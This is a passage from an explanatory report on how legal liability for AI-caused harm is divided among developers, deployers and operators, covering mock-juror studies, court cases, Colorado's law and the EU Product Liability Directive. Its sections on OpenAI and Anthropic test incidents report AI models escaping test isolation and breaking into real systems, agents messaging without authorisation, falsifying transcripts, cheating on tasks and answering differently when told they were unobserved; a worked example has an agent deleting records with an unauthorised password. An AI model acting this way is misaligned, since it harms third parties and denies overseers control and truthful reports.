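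The proposal's "responsibility tensor" is a three-way table with an entry for each combination of party, harm and dimension of responsibility. The paper discusses eight dimensions, including law, morality, technical standards and professional practice. A party's overall share is a weighted average of its entries. Suppose the developer's entries are 0.6 for technical standards and 0.2 for professional practice, and a court uses only those two. With equal weights, the developer's share is 40%. If technical standards carry 80% of the weight, the share rises to 52%, which adds $120,000 to the developer's bill when the total is $1 million.

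Hu and colleagues accept that the weights reflect values people disagree about. They want the weights recorded in advance so that people can see and contest them. That would improve on a jury's unstated weights, though the owner of the records would probably have had no say in choosing them.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, monitors using partial logs from four sets of test tasks predicted much better than chance which runs would fail. In one example, a badly aimed web search was associated with a 51% risk of failure, and a jump to an outside search engine with 43%. Hu and colleagues connect the first with the developer of the agent's search tool and the second with the platform operator, but this is their own reading of the logs. The monitors estimate whether a run will fail but don't measure what any company contributed, and the example doesn't assign numerical shares of responsibility.

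### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

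OpenAI had trained the models, built the test setup and run the tests, so it was developer, deployer and operator. Its findings still separate fairly well into those roles. As developer, it had run training that reinforced increasingly elaborate ways of cheating on tasks. As deployer, it had left out safeguards that protect its public products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. As operator, it missed warnings. One team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

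A court would not need to divide fault among these roles, because one company would pay for all of them. Any remaining share could fall only on outsiders. The makers of the benchmark unintentionally included impossible tasks, which drove much of the agents' behaviour. Suppliers' software and Hugging Face's own systems had unknown security flaws, and some users had left login credentials exposed. The case for moving much of the loss to these outsiders looks weak, because an unknown flaw is not necessarily the result of carelessness and OpenAI chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI does not assign percentages of fault in its account.

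Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated separately over six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR reported no undisclosed redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, so the public account of what OpenAI could have learned from them comes largely from its own work.

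The logs were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. In the example accident, the storage company's access log would therefore be especially valuable, provided the agent could not alter it. METR has since argued that outside investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

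### Anthropic's test incidents

In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Both companies' choices mattered: Anthropic was the developer and operator, and the partner's role was closest to a deployer's.

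In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It revised that explanation in September and now considers that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet and acted recklessly. The first explanation emphasizes the open connection, and the second emphasizes how Anthropic trained the model. Both can be true. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and a model that stopped at the first clear signs of a real target would probably have prevented the harm too. On that view, the failures combined as in version A.

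Anthropic tested its explanation by rerunning parts of the incidents with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but did not significantly change what it did. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. This result is relevant to the partner's share of responsibility, because none of the original instructions specified which systems were within the exercise. Specifying them looks like an easy precaution, but the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and its effect might have faded. The reruns can't show whether it would have, because they began partway through and carried over the model's earlier behaviour.

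Another Claude model had stopped its attack unprompted once it recognised that its target was real. It continued in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. During reruns, Mythos 5 was asked whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers it had been told were private and in 13% of the others. The same caution applies to an agent's apparent confession after it deletes a database.

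Even the party that holds the logs can overlook an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If the company had kept transcripts for only 30 days, the one from January would have been gone by August.

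## The AI system's own share of the blame

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5's behavior in its tests to be reckless, a word people normally use about someone they blame. Nobody can sue an AI system, so in a lawsuit the blame would have to fall on a company or a person. Who can be sued, whether the system caused the harm, and whether it deserves any of the blame are three separate questions.

The agent in the example accident was certainly a cause, since the records would have survived if it had never sent the delete command. A worn brake cable can be a cause in the same sense, but responsibility usually also requires the ability to understand what one is doing and to act differently as a result. The ability to pay for the harm is a separate matter, and an AI system has no money of its own.

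### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI systems can do harm for which nobody at all is responsible. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap*, which is about machines that go on learning after their makers release them. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
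2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So when it does harm because of something it has learned, nobody is responsible.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could misjudge a situation, and the officer who sent it out did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

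Many critics reject the claim about prediction because, as in negligence law, foreseeing the general kind of harm can be enough for responsibility. This reply covers the accident in the worked example, but not a case where careful testing gave no sign of the problem.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggested that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then have someone to hold to account, but agreeing to this can't make a person blameworthy for something they had no power to prevent, so the agreement works better as a promise to pay compensation.

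The law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. Keepers of wild animals, for example, pay for injuries they took every care to avoid. Victims can therefore be fully compensated even when nobody is to blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, was more concerned about punishment. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, they may choose a scapegoat, such as the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone.

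Only a fairly modest version of the argument remains. Nobody is to blame for many ordinary accidents, such as a healthy tree falling on a car in a storm. AI accidents seem different mainly because the system's behaviour resembles wrongdoing. But somebody still has to bear the loss. Suppose that in version A the developer had tested its model thoroughly and found nothing, that careful deployers did not yet require confirmation, and that the employee had received no warning. Under negligence law, the owner of the records would then bear the whole $1,000,000.

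### Where the system's share could go

Suppose instead that all three parties were careless, as in the original accident, and that jurors can also blame the agent. They assign 20% to the agent, 16% to the developer, 40% to the deployer and 24% to the operator. The agent cannot pay, so the law needs a rule for its 20%. In the table, the three human parties are solvent and pay only their own shares.

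| Treatment of the agent's 20% | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Operator pays | Owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by the deployer's employee | $160,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Wrong by the operator's employee | $160,000 | $400,000 | $440,000 | $0 |
| Defect in the developer's product | $360,000 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Spread in proportion to fault | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
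| Legal person with $50,000 of its own | $160,000 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 |

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. Under the American Restatement, the employer owes the employee's entire share as well as its own. Adding the employee's share can increase what the employer owes by much more than that share, as the Pennsylvania appeal *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021) illustrates.

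A labour union in Philadelphia had given a car to an employee, Tina Johnson, who was on call day and night. While she was at a family gathering, her husband Cleveland, who was drunk and had a suspended licence, drove the car and hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, who suffered permanent brain injuries. The jury set the damages at $12.98 million and assigned 36% of the liability to Cleveland, 19% to Tina and 45% to the union. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with at least 60% of the liability can owe the whole award. The trial judge held the union liable for only its own 45%, or $5.84 million before interest. The appeal court reversed, because the jury could have found that Tina was acting in the course of her employment. Adding her 19% raised the union's share to 64%, so Spencer could collect the whole award from it.

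The same rule would matter in the worked example of the accident. If the agent counts as the deployer's employee, the deployer's share is exactly 60%, and in Pennsylvania the owner could collect the full $1,000,000 from the deployer even if the operator were bankrupt. If the law instead spreads the agent's share among the other parties, the deployer's share is 50% and it owes only $500,000.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, a company would have to pay for a human writer's mistakes but not for an AI system's, which would reward it for replacing the writer. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about layoffs. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves unclear which company is the employer when one sells an agent and another puts it to work. In the table, that choice moves $200,000 between the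 deployer and the operator.

The comparison with employees also needs adjusting. An employer is normally liable only if the employee was at fault, so a court would have to ask whether a careful person doing the agent's job would have deleted the records. It would also have to decide whether the agent stayed within its job. Pennsylvania courts consider whether the employee was doing the kind of work the job involved, roughly within the authorised time and place, and at least partly to serve the employer. The agent was working on its assigned task, but nobody had authorised it to use an administrator's password.

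Product liability would treat the agent's behaviour as a defect in something a company sold. This suits a model that tends to delete data when something blocks it, but it is harder to apply to a model that makes one bad choice among thousands of good ones. It also risks blaming the developer twice, because the developer's 16% already reflects its decision to release a flawed model, and the agent's 20% may be blame for the same flaw. That raises a doubt about giving the agent any share in this accident, since its tendency to delete data is the developer's failure.

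Dividing the agent's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault treats it like a bankrupt defendant's share. The operator then pays part of it for having left a password exposed, and a careless owner would pay part too. The method fails if no person or company was at fault, because there are no other shares to increase.

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, arguing among other things that the idea overestimated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament recommended that any new liability law start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

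An AI system with legal personhood would differ from a company, although, as supporters can point out, companies are also legal persons and their owners' liability is also limited. People run a company and lose money when it pays damages. An AI system would have only the assets that somebody chose to give it, so a developer could protect itself by giving it very little. Compulsory insurance would ensure payment, but a legislature could require developers, deployers or operators to buy it, so making the system a legal person adds nothing to the victim's protection.

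### How the law answers now

Air Canada tried something close to the electronic-person defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

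California law gives a similar answer in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The bill is simple, but its effect is limited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would use the bill to exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis describes September 2025 amendments that clarified the point, and the final text expressly allows such evidence. One of the bill's supporters acknowledged that it would not make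 a victim's case easier to prove.

Under AB 316, none of the three parties in the worked accident could use the responsibility gap as a defense by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Each could still blame the other two, and the developer could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. If all three had been careful, the owner would still recover nothing, because AB 316 makes no one else liable.

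A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026 and ordered Google to stop making false statements about two related publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). A search for the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" had produced a summary that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions. The system had confused the publisher with other firms, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

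Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it, and that summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every one. It attributed the summary to Google because only Google could influence the AI system and its algorithms. The court was also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people might have no remedy for other false statements, since the linked websites had never made them.

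In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the case unusual for its liability theory rather than for the falsehood. But the judgment is a preliminary injunction, which requires no proof of fault under German law, and it awarded no damages. After the ruling, Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google was set to appeal, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision that took a different approach.

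All of these answers assign the system's share to a company or a person, but they don't determine which one. Google built and ran its own system, and Moffatt brought his claim only against the airline. A court with a separate developer, deployer and operator before it would still have to choose among the treatments in the table.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Jurors may make that choice without any rule to guide them. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested what happens when people blame an AI system and then learn that they can't. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases, giving 398 sets of answers. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the company that had developed and deployed the AI system and the operator, whom the paper calls the user.

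- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice, partly with AI, and posted the recordings. A scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the system's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel. The company trained its system on the text, other users retrieved long excerpts, and the author lost a book deal.
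- **Data loss:** An agent deleted a neighbour's business data from a shared server, as described earlier.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the operator and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the system was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, with a calculator showing the result.

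Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system more often in the manuscript (40% of answers) and data-loss (37%) cases than in the kidnapping (16%) and diet (10%) cases. The company had contributed to the harm only in the first two, so participants may have been blaming the system for what its maker had done. Whether they thought everyday AI systems had minds made little difference.

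Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share of the blame moves to the victim or the operator. They measure it in two ways and explain both using the example of three participants who gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase.

| | Victim | Company | Operator | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
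| Participant P099, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant P033, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take the system's entire 15%. P167 gave the company all of it, so no blame leaked. P099 moved 2 points to the victim and 6 to the operator, a leakage of 8 points. P033 moved 15 points to the victim and 10 to the operator, a leakage of 25 points.

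Under the proportional measure, everyone's share should instead grow by the same factor. Dividing the original shares by 0.85 gives the victim 11.8%, the company 47.1% and the operator 41.2%. P099's answer matches these figures after rounding, so it has no proportional leakage. P033 still gave the victim 13.2 points too many and the operator 3.8 too many, a proportional leakage of about 17 points. Under comparative fault, the victim in P033's version would recover at most $75,000, compared with $90,000 in P167's.

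By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. It went to the victim alone in 23 sets, to the operator alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 sets, or 27%. This measure excludes two sets that had put all the blame on the AI system, because they had no other blame to scale up.

The 73% figure depends on the view that the company should answer for everything its system does. Someone who rejects that view could consider P099's answer fair. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI system changed how people compared the remaining parties. But the experiment had no group that answered the question twice with the AI system still available, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered.

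Another result supports the earlier suspicion that fault can be ranked more reliably than measured. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped to cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. But when the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling.

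The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their percentages to get around legal thresholds. A third of participants learned rules without a threshold, and the rest each learned one of four rules with a threshold, such as one barring victims from recovering damages if they bore at least 50% of the fault. Shares crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 sets of answers (3.9%) under the threshold rules and 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically reliable effect on its own. Together, they raised the proportion of outcomes that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

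The few who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% but gave the same explanation as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could introduce joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Victims could then recover damages for blame that had shifted to an operator with no money, but not for blame that had shifted to the victims themselves. Nguyen and colleagues think jurors would be unlikely to blame a faultless company just to make it pay. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because participants never learned whether any party could pay and so had little reason to blame the company for that purpose.

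The participants also differed from a real jury. They were experienced online survey-takers with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Participants read a paragraph about each case, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and never had to agree with anyone else. Deliberation might either correct or spread answers like P033's.

### Blame on separate scales

Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) found that when a person and a machine shared the driving and both made an error, people blamed the machine less. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations tested. These experiments predate today's AI agents,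 and a machine that shares the driving has little room to choose its own goals.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who made the choices. In five experiments, online participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Unlike fault shares, these ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less. About 160 people took part in the main comparison.

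| Who made the choices | Operator as cause | AI as cause | Operator's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Operator asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever chose the hacking. Also giving the AI system its own goal made almost no further difference. The second row is closest to the worked accident because in both, the operator gave an innocent instruction and the agent chose a harmful way to carry it out.

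In another experiment, the AI system ordered the hacking and a person carried it out. Participants gave the person a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI system that had obeyed a person. Following orders seems to excuse an AI system much more than it excuses a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI system as less free to refuse.

A fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had learned from its tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors, and in the other it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause about equally in both versions. The similar ratings are surprising because the Restatement counts awareness of a risk as a reason for a larger share of responsibility. However, the versions also differed in what the operator did, so comparing them doesn't isolate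 the effect of the developer's knowledge. Adding the developer barely changed the ratings of the AI system but lowered the operator's, and the drop was significant when the operator had only asked for money.

The responsibility gap therefore does not seem to describe how people think, since participants who saw the AI system as a major cause still blamed its developer. But these participants could give both the AI system and the developer a high score. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, jurors had only 100 points to divide, so any points they gave the AI system had to come from someone else, which may be why blame moved around so much. All five of Carro and Lagnado's experiments used variations on one short story about bank hacking, so the results may not carry over to a deleted database.

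The last experiment split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the operator only asked for money, participants gave the operator an average rating of 25 as a cause, compared with 51 among other participants who read about a single system. The Shapley value has a similar weakness, because splitting one party into two can change the other parties' shares. An operator's lawyer might therefore gain by describing an agent to the jury as several programs, even though the accident would be the same.

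## Laws and bills that divide liability among AI developers and deployers

A legislature can decide in advance how courts should divide a loss, so that less depends on how a lawyer describes the AI system. Colorado has done this for discrimination claims, and the European Union's new rules on defective products determine who must compensate people for certain harms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, has drafted a more detailed rule for American states to adopt. None of the three includes a formula for calculating each party's percentage of the loss.

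### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether an employer hires them or a bank lends to them. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It drops the earlier law's duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and focuses on notices, explanations and human review (Dupree and Bates, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the start, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November.

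An employer that uses a screening tool is a "deployer" under this law, although it would be the operator in the worked accident. A "developer" is anyone who makes or sells such a tool, makes a component meant for one, or modifies other software so that it becomes one. Both the developer and the deployer in the worked accident could therefore be "developers" in Colorado. A company is not a developer if its component was used in such a tool without its knowledge, which could protect the maker of a general-purpose model.

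The law gives nobody a new right to sue. But when someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court must divide fault among the companies "based on their relative fault for the violation". The law lists no factors for doing this, so it gives courts even less guidance than the American Restatement, which lists two. Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, and one of them wins $100,000. The court would have to compare the vendor's poor testing with the employer's failure to check the rankings. If the discrimination rule prohibits a practice because of its effects, regardless of intent, there may be little fault to compare. The judges in *Daly* had the same difficulty with product defects.

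The vendor is liable under this rule only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Because the list is joined by "or", a vendor that advertises a tool for hiring probably can't avoid liability by forbidding that use in its terms. But if the vendor offered the tool only for planning shifts and the employer used it to choose whom to promote, the vendor isn't liable under the rule, even if the misuse was easy to foresee, which would weigh against the vendor under ordinary negligence law.

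The law also voids any contract term that makes one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. The ban protects vendors and customers alike, and both may still buy insurance. The one exception is that a vendor that supplied the documentation the law requires can still make its customer cover claims that arise from unintended uses. The law's effect on liability caps is less clear. A cap doesn't promise to pay anyone's damages, but the ban extends to terms that have "the effect of" holding a party harmless, and a low cap comes close to doing that.

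In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. The state kept the January start date in its October draft but promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". That promise applies only to the attorney general's own cases and would not protect a company from a rejected applicant's discrimination lawsuit.

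### The joint liability Colorado did not adopt

Senator Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2026 law, introduced a much stricter bill in a 2025 special session. That bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, would have made the developer of an algorithmic system and the firm using it jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the system's use facilitated, not only discrimination. It would also have expressly overridden the Colorado statute under which defendants generally pay only their own shares. The 2026 law leaves that statute in place and creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

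If the employer in the example were bankrupt and the vendor 60% at fault, the applicant would collect $60,000 under several liability but the full $100,000 under the 2025 bill.

The bill also had a defence for misuse, but it was harder to establish than the one in the 2026 law. The vendor would have had to show that its customer's misuse caused the violation and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent this. It would also have had to show either that it neither intended nor could have foreseen the misuse, or that it had specifically disallowed it in its disclosures. Under the 2026 law, it is enough that the vendor neither intended nor offered the use. Dupree and Bates report that attempts to amend the law in 2025 failed to produce a replacement, and that a working group then drafted the framework for the 2026 version.

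### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares the seller of an AI tool under these rules to a kettle manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

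The Directive covers products first sold or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text set the date one day later, which left products launched on 9 December under neither the new directive nor the one it replaces. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Each member state must pass its own law to carry out the Directive. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Some Austrian victims may have to wait for a national law, because a directive alone generally gives nobody a claim against a private company.

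A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, the effects of other products likely to be connected to it, and whether it can keep learning after release. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for the money they lose. In the worked accident, the owner of the records can claim nothing under the Directive, because it is a company and the records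 were business data.

The Directive makes several parties liable for the harms it covers. A company that builds a product, or puts its own name on it, counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defects in the product, including those caused by components it integrated. A component's maker is also liable if that component made the product defective. A deployer that builds an agent on someone else's model is therefore liable for the model's defects, together with the model's developer. If either is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. A firm that only runs the agent is not liable under the Directive, but may be liable under national negligence law.

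A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it to use, becomes a manufacturer too. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. The new manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not change.

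Liability for a retrained model therefore depends partly on whether the original manufacturer authorised the retraining. A modification that the manufacturer authorised counts as within its control, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the modification introduced the defect later. A developer that sells retraining as a service may remain liable for the result, unlike the maker of the altered moulding machine in New York. A manufacturer that still controls its software also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

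Under the Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's conduct does not reduce what they owe the victim. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* would have been such a third party, so if the Directive had applied to the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensatory damages rather than 33% of it. A court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the victim's own fault, but the Directive does not set the size of the reduction.

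A company that has paid the victim can try to recover money from the other liable companies, but national law governs how much. Contract terms can't reduce what the victim receives, but they can determine which company bears the cost in the end, so they can still leave it with the "squeezed middle" of application developers. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't recover money from the supplier of a software component if the supplier is a very small or small company and the manufacturer agreed by contract not to seek recourse against it. The largest AI developers are too big to qualify for this protection.

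### Evidence and presumptions

The Directive also helps victims when the defendant holds the evidence they need. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

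Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or its causal link to the damage if the claimant shows that it is likely and that proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would make it easier to prove that a model was defective without rerunning an incident hundreds of times. But a defendant only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that routinely erased its logs after 30 days could argue that it had nothing left to disclose, and a court might then have no reason to presume a defect on that ground.

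### The AI Act and the withdrawn directive

The EU AI Act assigns duties to companies but does not assign liability for damages. For example, the provider of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation to companies that build on it, and a firm using a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with powers ranging from requests for information to fines. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, pointed out that a fine punishes the company but does not compensate anyone.

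A victim can use a company's breach of the AI Act to establish a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive if the breached requirement is a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the damage the victim suffered.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its two main measures were a rebuttable presumption that would have made causation easier to prove and a power for courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission had already announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", when Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in May 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after the American vice president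 had criticised European AI regulation, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

The European Commission's withdrawal of its AI liability proposal became official in October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge it in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). A study for Parliament had found both directives inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended a dedicated strict liability regime (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*).

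Parliament debated the directive's withdrawal again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

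Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. According to Soares, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability.

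Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. But the phone charger is a weak example for the other side, because the Product Liability Directive will soon treat AI systems much like chargers. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. The Directive applies only to products that someone has put on the market or into service, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving it did neither. The unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in might therefore fall outside it. Businesses cannot claim under the Directive and must still prove fault and causation under national law. The withdrawn proposal would have made these easier to prove, but would not have divided the loss among several companies at fault.

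### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

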